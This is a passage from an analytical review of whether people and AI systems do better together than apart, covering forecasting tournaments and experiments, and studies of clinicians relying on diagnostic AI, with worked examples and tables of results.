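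IARPA later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to compare people with time-series models, which project past numbers into the future, and to test whether people forecast better when they can see the models' predictions (*The hybrid confirmation tree*, 2026). *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry, SAGE, combined human and model forecasts and beat a baseline of people alone. This is augmentation, but the result is for the whole system and doesn't show whether individuals who saw a model's forecast used it well.

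Schoenegger and colleagues also describe a 2017 method called Human Forest. People chose which past events to treat as similar to the one in question, and a historical database supplied the base rate. These forecasters beat statistical models.

### An experiment with a language-model assistant

Language models can discuss a forecast, which time-series models could not. On 21 November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues asked 1,152 people from the recruitment site Prolific to forecast six numbers for the end of December, including an American transport share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights in operation. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance. After they excluded people who failed an attention check or never used their assistant, 991 remained.

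The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three chat assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, without internet access. One was told to reason like a superforecaster, and the other to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

The table shows average error as a multiple of the spread of the control group's answers. The last two columns show scores for each group's median answer, which serves as a simple crowd forecast.

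| Assistant | Individuals, six questions | Individuals, without Bitcoin question | Crowd, six questions | Crowd, without Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

On all six questions, the superforecasting assistant cut individual errors by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. This ranking depended on one question about the total computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many people may have answered with the price of a bitcoin in dollars. The median answer in the overconfident group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant cut errors by 41% and the overconfident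 one by 29%. The researchers had not planned to drop the question, and they also departed from their plan by trimming extreme answers in every group instead of only in the control group.

The improvement is surprising because models of that period forecast poorly on their own. In a 2023 tournament, GPT-4 did worse than the median of a human crowd and was not statistically significantly better than random guessing. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant directly for its six answers, those answers were off by 13% to 471%.

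A rough figure can still help someone who has no idea how many planes are flying. The overconfident assistant's estimate was 46% too high, but its users had an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.39 in the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues also suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the study's design cannot separate these explanations.

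The crowd results are less encouraging. Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant improved individual answers but made the group's median worse than the control group's. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone picked up from the same adviser. With all six questions included, the assisted group's median was better than the control group's, so the result only suggests a risk.

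The experiment had no group without an assistant and did not score the assistants alone on the same scale as the participants. It therefore shows augmentation relative to a weak chatbot but cannot show complementarity.

### From trailing to parity

The models have since caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench regularly tests AI systems on new questions about the future. Half are "dataset questions" generated from records such as share prices, and half are "market questions" from prediction platforms. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 still trailed superforecasters on the benchmark, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better).

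In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The system closest to them, from Cassi AI, uses an ensemble of models and a search system that gathers current information. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

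The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, followed the same course. People took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. In July, forecasters on the site gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot won on 5 September, and other AI systems took second and fifth place. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to the Hindustan Times article, the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest covers only four months.

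Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. The bot team's score against the professionals, where zero means equal performance, was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

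### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. The company, which grew out of the tournament team and sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the institute collected the human forecasts only once, in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. The AI systems have improved since then but are still compared with those 2024 forecasts.

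The Forecasting Research Institute makes part of this criticism itself, warning that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time. It also says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by the start of December. The Metaculus comparison avoids the extrapolation problem because its professionals forecast in the same season as the bots, and it also finds near-parity.

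Good Judgment's other complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), tested whether entrants added anything beyond the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

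Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 settled market questions, compared with 0.100 for the market. Cassi's system beat the market by slightly more, 0.022 compared with 0.017. Both therefore seem to use information that the market price doesn't reflect, but ForecastBench can't show whether it is the same information. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and Cassi's system answered different ones in 2026, so nobody can pool and score their forecasts.

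In spring 2026, professional forecasters and bots answered 99 of the same questions on Metaculus. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of them, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This suggests that the two teams were wrong about different things. Scoring their combined forecasts on those questions would test whether together they are more accurate than either team alone.

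Pooling helps most when people and AI forecast equally well, so its value also depends on how long parity lasts. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an article quoted by Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance limits accuracy and that people are already close to that limit. If so, people and AI will stay level, with little room for either to improve. Otherwise, forecasting will move down the table at the start of this section, and human forecasts will deserve less and less weight.

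### Thirty ventures and one best model

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to predict which of 30 American technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. Both groups made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, using the same anonymous 500-word summaries, which left out the amounts raised so far.

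Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers shared the same comparisons, three per person. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any technology. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between each predicted order and the actual one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

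| Forecaster | Rank correlation with funds raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| Best model and best investor, combined | 0.67 |

Adding the best investor's judgement to the best model's forecast made it worse. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which human judgement adds random error to the model's forecast. With only 30 projects, the gap between the best model and the best investor could just about be due to chance (p = 0.063), but the gap between the best model and the managers was clear.

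The combination that scored 0.67 was simple and had no learned weights. A rough calculation suggests that better weights would not have beaten the model alone. The investors' rankings had correlations of about 0.2 to 0.58 with those of the top models. If the best investor's correlation with Gemini was 0.58, an equal mix should score (0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2 × 0.58), or 0.67, which matches the result. The best possible weighting would then score 0.74, the same as the model alone. At a correlation of 0.2, it would have scored 0.80. This investor's rankings were apparently too similar to the model's to add much.

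An investor normally meets the founders, tries the product and calls a contact in the industry, but here everyone read the same summary. The design gave people little chance to use facts the model lacked, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The result shows that a model can weigh a shared set of facts better than these people could, but not how much an investor's private knowledge could add to a forecast.

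The managers also had a strength that overall accuracy didn't show. Their combined top five projects raised 85% of the money that the true top five raised, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. The managers ranked mediocre projects badly but spotted the big successes, which matter most to someone choosing where to invest.

### A pilot study of who gains from AI

Ming (2026) argues in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* that averages hide a few people who use AI very well. Ming recruited 78 students and other adults in Berkeley and put them in teams of three, twelve without AI and fourteen with one of four language models. Each team forecast ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each person gave their own probabilities.

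Ming then sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer, "Validators" used it to check their own earlier guess, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it, exploring what events might intervene while the model handled the data. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

| Forecaster | People | Score |
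|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four models alone, average | – | 5.5 |
| Two best models alone | – | 4.6 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The Cyborgs were more accurate than any of the models, which would count as complementarity. The Validators did worse than people without AI. Cyborgs scored much higher on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing others' perspectives. Among people with AI, intelligence test scores did not predict accuracy.

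These results come from nine Cyborgs and nine Validators. Ming identified the styles afterward instead of assigning them, so the study cannot show that adopting the Cyborg style would make anyone a better forecaster. Ming writes that the Cyborgs matched or beat the market, but their 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. That comparison is also imprecise because the study did not fix when people made their forecasts relative to the market price. Two of the four models had only 8 billion parameters, so the average of the four is easy to beat. Ming presents the study as a pilot and is preparing a larger replication.

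A side experiment gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Of these people, 30% were Cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main study. But those who would have copied the model's answers did no better than people without AI, and nearly everyone disliked using the model.

### Do people now only add noise?

The results of Csaszar and colleagues support a general case against keeping people in forecasting:

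1. AI forecasts at least as well as the best available people.
2. People's forecasts contain random error, since the same person may answer the same question differently on different days, while a model is far more consistent.
3. Mixing in a person's forecast therefore makes the AI's forecast worse on average.

The first premise is roughly true of short-term questions on public events, though the evidence there supports only a tie. The second is also largely true. However, Csaszar and colleagues add that switching from people to AI replaces errors that vary between individuals with a model's systematic errors. Different models also tend to make the same errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated predictions, so asking another one adds little.

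The conclusion does not follow from these premises, because random error lowers the weight that a forecast deserves without making it worthless. Suppose a person knows facts that would justify moving a calibrated machine's forecasts by a typical 5 percentage points, up or down. The person makes these corrections with a random error of a typical 15 points. The table shows how far each forecast falls short of one that uses all the facts perfectly:

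| Forecast | Brier score above the best possible |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.00250 |
| One person alone | 0.02250 |
| Machine and one person, equal weights | 0.00625 |
| Machine and one person, 10% weight on the person | 0.00225 |
| Machine and the average of nine such people, equal weights | 0.00125 |

The person is far less accurate than the machine, so weighting their forecasts equally gives a worse result than using the machine alone, as it did with the 30 ventures. But giving the person a 10% weight improves on the machine, and averaging nine people's forecasts cancels enough random error to halve the machine's shortfall. This assumes that all nine know the same facts and that their random errors are independent. If they all consult the same assistant first, their errors will be correlated and much of the benefit will disappear.

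The same pattern appears among AI models in forecasting tournaments. Aitchison and colleagues found that Grok 4 contributed disproportionately to the best ensembles because its predictions were less correlated with those of other leading models. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can even add more than a stronger but redundant one. But adding forecasters without regard to skill makes an ensemble worse. In the summer comparison with the professionals, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

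The noise argument is therefore a strong reason not to give a less accurate person the final word, or equal weight by default, but a weak reason to exclude that person's forecast when its weight can be learned from past cases. In practice the gain from including it may be tiny, and an organisation with no record of past forecasts has no reliable way to find the right weight.

### Where people may still know more

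Searching public records no longer gives people much advantage over AI. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future (2026) that Preseen's agents read election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour. People can still learn things that nobody has written down, such as what an official says in private or what a factory looks like on a visit. Tournaments built on public questions rarely reward this knowledge, so their results are a poor measure of its value.

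People may also be better at recognising when a market is wrong. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system that relied heavily on market trackers only matched the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market probability was in the low 90s. A 92% forecast would have scored only 0.0064 worse on the Brier score, and one correct forecast cannot show that certainty was justified. Good Judgment also chose the example and has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

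Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a market crash if a particular party wins an election. They are closer to what a decision-maker needs than a plain forecast. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems at the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that in November 2026 the institute's researchers still thought top superforecasters were better than AI at conditional questions, though they were working on a new test and would not say how AI compared with the average smart person.

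People and AI are harder to compare on long-term questions, because capable AI forecasters are too new to have a record on them. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead. His opinion is informed, but he has a stake in AI forecasting, and nobody has tested the claim rigorously.

Human and AI forecasters have tended to err in the same direction about progress in AI. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year at 5%, and AI then solved one. Combining their forecasts would not have helped, because both gave too little weight to rapid change. On such questions, a forecaster who reasons differently could add more than another superforecaster, even if their overall record is worse.

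People also have to decide what to ask. When Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster answered 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. Good Judgment collects its topics from decision-makers because they have little use for a precise answer to the wrong question. Tournaments can't measure how well people choose questions, since the organisers settle the wording before anyone forecasts.

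Cost will determine how often people consult human forecasters. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times article, while the AI company FutureSearch can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. For most questions, a small improvement in the Brier score won't justify the difference. It might be justified for a government considering a war or a company considering a large acquisition, where a small change in probability can be worth millions.

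## Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice in diagnosis

A forecaster can give an AI's probability a weight of 10%, but a doctor who has to name one diagnosis and disagrees with the AI must either switch to its answer or keep their own. Appropriate reliance means switching when the AI is right and not switching when it is wrong. This is difficult because nobody knows at the time which answer is right.

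### Eight patterns of reliance

To study reliance, researchers need three answers for each patient: the doctor's answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer, and the doctor's final answer. Each can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations that Campagner and colleagues call reliance patterns. The table lists them with invented results for two doctors, Dana and Emil, who judge the same 100 patients with the same AI. The AI is right for 80 patients, and each doctor's first answer is right for 70.

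| Doctor's first answer | AI | Final answer | Name of the pattern | Dana | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 10 | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 6 | 10 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 14 | 10 |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 2 | 6 |
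| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 8 | 4 |
| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 60 | 60 |

Some of the terms are confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" means that the doctor replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one, which most people would call taking good advice.

Dana and Emil each disagree with the AI about 30 patients and switch to its answer for 16 of them, so a measure of average trust in the AI would be 53% for both. But Dana's final answers are right about 82 patients and Emil's about 74. Of the 20 patients about whom only the AI is right, Dana switches for 14 and Emil for 10. Of the 10 about whom they are right and the AI is wrong, Dana switches for 2 and Emil for 6. Both do better with the AI than without it, which is augmentation, but only Dana achieves complementarity, because she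 also beats the AI's own score of 80.

### When the final answer beats the AI's

The final answers can differ in accuracy from the AI's in only two ways. Sometimes the doctor rescues one of the AI's errors, so that the AI is wrong and the final answer is right. Sometimes the doctor spoils one of its correct answers. So

final answers right − AI answers right = rescues − spoils

Dana corrects 8 of the AI's wrong diagnoses but gets 6 patients wrong that the AI had right, so she diagnoses two more patients correctly than the AI does. Emil corrects 4 but gets 10 wrong that the AI had right, so he diagnoses six fewer correctly than the AI.

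Campagner and colleagues turn this count into two formal conditions for a yes-or-no diagnosis, where exactly one side is right whenever the doctor and the AI disagree. Human Correction holds if the doctor is right in more than half of the cases where they override the AI and keep their original answer. Algorithmic Correction holds if the AI is right in more than half of the cases where the doctor switches to its answer. Campagner and colleagues prove that if doctors never abandon an answer they share with the AI, complementarity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. Dana meets both, because 8 of her 14 overrides and 14 of her 16 switches are right. Emil fails the first, because only 4 of 14 overrides are right.

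If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, Human Correction is enough by itself. The AI's lead means that

spoils + good switches > rescues + bad switches

because the left side counts the patients about whom only the AI was right, and the right side those about whom only the doctor was right. If rescues outnumber spoils, the inequality can hold only if good switches also outnumber bad ones. A hospital whose AI is better than its doctors can therefore check one figure, the share of overrides that turn out to be right. It must be above 50%.

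Appropriate reliance does not guarantee that a person advised by an AI will do better than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if people accept right advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. Suppose Dana had switched for only 11 of the 20 patients about whom only the AI was right. She would still meet both conditions, but she would have made 9 of the AI's right answers wrong and corrected 8 of its wrong ones. She would therefore have got 79 answers right, one fewer than the AI alone.

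### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven data sets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The data sets on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions used a real AI, and the other five used a simulated one. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how often clinicians gave the correct final diagnosis when only the AI or only their first diagnosis was right.

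| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final answer | Switched when only the AI was right | Kept their answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut, on video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
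| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

The AI improved the clinicians' answers in all seven tasks, but the final answers beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone only in the last three. In the other four, the AI alone outperformed the clinicians alone by 3 to 11 percentage points, and Human Correction failed in all four.

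The colitis result shows that complementarity is possible without appropriate reliance. The clinicians took the AI's advice in only a third of the cases where it was right and they were initially wrong. Their accuracy with the AI was still about 1.6 points higher than without it, because they were already more accurate than the AI and usually kept their right answers.

In the spinal X-ray study, clinicians sometimes changed their answer even though the AI agreed with it. In doing so, they corrected 10 errors but abandoned 16 right answers. This small loss hardly mattered because they handled disagreements well. They were right in 45 of the 54 cases where they overrode the AI, and their final answers were 9 points better than their first ones. But the study used only 12 X-ray images, so the result may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

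### Does a stronger AI suppress correction?

Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the first four tasks a "dominance trap". They think a strong AI can make clinicians less active, so that they stop catching its errors and the pair loses the benefit of having a person in it.

Their own counts suggest a different explanation for these four tasks. When the AI was wrong, clinicians kept their right answers 85% to 91% of the time, so there is little sign that it stopped them from correcting its errors. They lost potential accuracy because they also kept 59% to 84% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and these cases were more common because the AI was more accurate than they were. The knee MRI radiologists overrode the AI 440 times, and the AI was right in 238 of those cases. The clinicians judging colorectal lesions gave up their right answers most often, yet they achieved complementarity.

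These data are a poor test of suppression. Clinicians gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, which probably made deference less likely, and the tasks differed in many ways besides the strength of the AI. In the INSEAD experiment, radiologists who saw AI predictions made less use of patients' histories, which is more direct evidence that an AI can lead people to use less of what they know.

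A stronger AI makes complementarity harder to achieve even if people behave the same way, because it leaves them fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly reject. A doctor who corrects all 10 possible errors can beat the AI that is right about 80 patients by switching to its answer for just 11 of the 20 patients about whom only the AI is right. Now suppose that the AI is right about 95 patients and the doctor is still right about 70, including 3 of the 5 the AI gets wrong. Only the AI is right about 28 patients, and even a doctor who corrects all 3 errors has to switch for at least 26 of those patients, or 93%, to beat it. None of the seven groups of clinicians came close to that rate.

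### Trials of people using chatbots

The AI in those studies gave one answer per case. A chatbot's users also decide what to tell it, what to ask and when, and each choice can lose information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reviews earlier trials and reports mixed evidence that chatbots improve doctors' work.

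In a well-known trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Half could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians who didn't have it (2 to 30). The trial therefore failed to show even augmentation, an improvement over physicians working without the model, although the model could apparently have raised their scores a good deal. We can't tell from the group scores whether physicians rejected good suggestions or never got them because of the questions they asked.

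Goh and colleagues' 2025 trial tested decisions about patients' care rather than diagnosis, and physicians received information about each case in stages. This time GPT-4 modestly improved their scores. The model alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so the trial found augmentation but not complementarity.

Lay people got much less out of the models. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in nearly 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in at most about a third of cases, no better than a control group, so the study found neither augmentation nor complementarity. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that most patients could not communicate effectively with the models and so did not get the information the models could have provided.

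The 95% accuracy for "AI alone" comes from a model that read a complete, well-written description of the case. A patient at home has to notice which symptoms matter and mention them, so a model that relies on the patient's account may do much worse. A fair baseline for a medical chatbot would be its accuracy in conversation.

Cusacovich and colleagues came closer to this by having doctors hold spoken consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each saw 20 simulated patients, played by a voice version of GPT-4o and based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask. Afterwards the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, and three other family doctors judged them without knowing which consultations had used the assistant.

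The submitted list contained the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of unassisted consultations and 74.6% of assisted ones, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The 12.3-point gain has a wide confidence interval, from 2.7 to 22.6 points. The doctors' first choice was right in 47.8% of consultations without the assistant and 57% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds longer.

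Cusacovich and colleagues compared doctors using the assistant with the assistant alone, but reported only odds ratios. The doctors' odds of being right were 1.24 times the assistant's, but the confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the doctors could have been much better or much worse than the assistant. As Cusacovich and colleagues say, the trial shows that the assistant helped doctors (augmentation) but not whether doctors using it do better than the assistant alone (complementarity).

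The trial also tested whether the doctors relied on the assistant selectively. The researchers ran it in the background during the unassisted consultations, where the doctors couldn't see it, and recorded how often a doctor's first diagnosis matched its main suggestions:

| Assistant's main suggestion | Match when hidden | Match when displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
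| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Displaying a suggestion raised the doctors' agreement with it by about 17 points, whether it was right or wrong. The rise for wrong suggestions could be due to chance, but the best guess from these figures is that the doctors followed the assistant more without getting better at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones. Their accuracy could still improve because its suggestions were right in 62% of consultations. The doctors' average satisfaction rating for the system, 4.46 out of 5, does not reflect this problem.

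The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, by 44 points, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, by 8 points. But the researchers defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors got wrong. If those doctors were just unlucky with a case, it would count as hard and the assistant would look helpful. Cusacovich and colleagues therefore treat this result as a hypothesis.

The doctors without the assistant had no reference books, guidelines or internet, while Goh and colleagues' control group could use its usual sources. This may explain part of the difference between the two results. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues add that chatbots may help more when physicians are trained to use AI or follow a set procedure for working with it.

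### The argument for taking the doctor out

In a *JAMA* essay, Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors oppose having doctors correct an AI that outperforms them. Their argument starts from the claim that language models match or beat physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They predict that AI working alone will be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

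Medical Economics describes the studies behind the five claims. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably for taking a medical history 85% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost per case, though the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 randomised trial tested a much narrower task than diagnosis, adjusting insulin doses. Patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

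Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the triage notes of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, while two attending physicians did so in 55% and 50%. These figures compare the model with doctors working alone from the same notes, so they don't show how well a doctor who had examined the patient would do with the model's help.

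Emanuel and his co-authors give two reasons why doctors would make a more accurate AI's answers worse. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies have found it, most strongly among highly trained experts. The radiologists who rejected the AI's correct reading of a knee scan in 84% of cases fit this description. But the clinicians who judged colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays accepted correct advice about four times out of five, and radiologists at a large American health system cut their rejections of an AI's positive findings from 30% to 12% within two years. Aversion seems to depend on the tool and on experience with it.

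The other reason is deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice, which researchers have observed in endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. If it spreads, doctors will catch fewer of the AI's errors just as those errors become rarer and harder to notice.

The conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from either reason. Dana's AI was ten points better than she was, and she still improved on it. A hospital can find out whether its doctors are like Dana or like Emil by recording their first and final answers. The essay's conclusion is a sensible default for a hospital that has no such record and whose AI is much better than its doctors.

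### The American Medical Association's reply

The American Medical Association (AMA) had already taken the opposite position in June 2026, when it adopted policies that AI should be an assistive tool and never an autonomous decision-maker. Within days of the *JAMA* essay, it published a framework for the physician's role, written with the Digital Medicine Society. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the framework lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible stewardship of technology as duties that stay with physicians as individual tasks change.

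John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. He said AI tools can add to that practice, but "it's an art". He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. These objections concern what medicine includes and what patients want, and largely do not address the *JAMA* claim about diagnosis. A patient may want a human doctor and still be better off if that doctor does not overrule the AI's diagnosis.

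Whyte's other objections do address the evidence. According to TecnoAndroid, Whyte considers many of the studies weak because they were simulations or the people judging the answers were not blinded, and notes that some don't support the thesis. Whyte also cites the finding that most patients communicate badly with language models. Emanuel answers that fewer than four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared and that the prediction concerns the next four. AMIE's ratings for taking a history give some support to that optimism, but they came from simulated patients, who may be much easier to question than real patients who are frightened or confused.

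Emanuel and his co-authors concede that a few studies since 2024 found physicians as good as AI or better, including in cases with atypical features, and that language models can still behave unpredictably when testers try to mislead them. A doctor would be most likely to correct an AI's error in unusual cases.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, takes a position between the two. He accepts that people sometimes make the AI's result worse, according to TecnoAndroid, and agrees with Emanuel that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he calls the essay too "techno-optimistic" because it neglects what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He compares physicians to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because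 they also took in parcels and listened to complaints. On this view, a doctor might explain a grave prognosis or help a patient choose between treatments without having the last word on the diagnosis.

Wachter's colleague Sumant Ranji is also cautious because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement (Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*). Most studies on both sides measure how well someone performs a task, but a better diagnosis helps patients only if the right treatment follows. Trials could settle much of the dispute by assigning real patients to a doctor, an AI or both and comparing their health afterwards. Medical Economics reports that liability, regulation and payment rules currently limit how far researchers can test AI alone in live clinics.

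## Interfaces that let people form their own judgement

The design of a screen can lead doctors to accept a program's estimate before they have formed their own. Suppose the pneumonia program's 40% estimate appears beside the X-ray as soon as the image opens. The radiologist starts from that number, looks for something that would explain it, and may stop looking after finding a shadow that does. Accepting the estimate takes one click, while rejecting it opens a form that takes two minutes. A radiologist who rejects the estimate for 15 X-rays in a shift would spend half an hour on forms, which is a reason to agree in close cases.

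Designers can change when the AI's answer appears, what appears, and whether the person sees it at all. Many of these changes make people accept fewer wrong answers, but they help only if people don't also reject too many right ones and have the extra time they need at work.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest way to let people form their own judgement is to ask for their answer before showing them the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 American physicians, using the same written cases as the trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 barely helped. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner. In the "second opinion" group, 43 physicians answered each case using their normal reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. GPT-4 listed its own diagnoses, set out where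 the two lists agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. The physicians then kept or revised their answers. The other 27, the "first opinion" group, could use GPT-4 from the start.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their normal sources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The physicians did better with the AI than without it in either order, which is augmentation, but there is no sign of complementarity. The differences between the two orders and between the physicians and the AI alone could both be due to chance.

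On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a real decision, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. A likely reason is that people rely more on an answer they see early, which helps when the AI is more accurate than they are. After consulting the AI, the second-opinion group scored higher on these parts in 52 cases and lower in 12.

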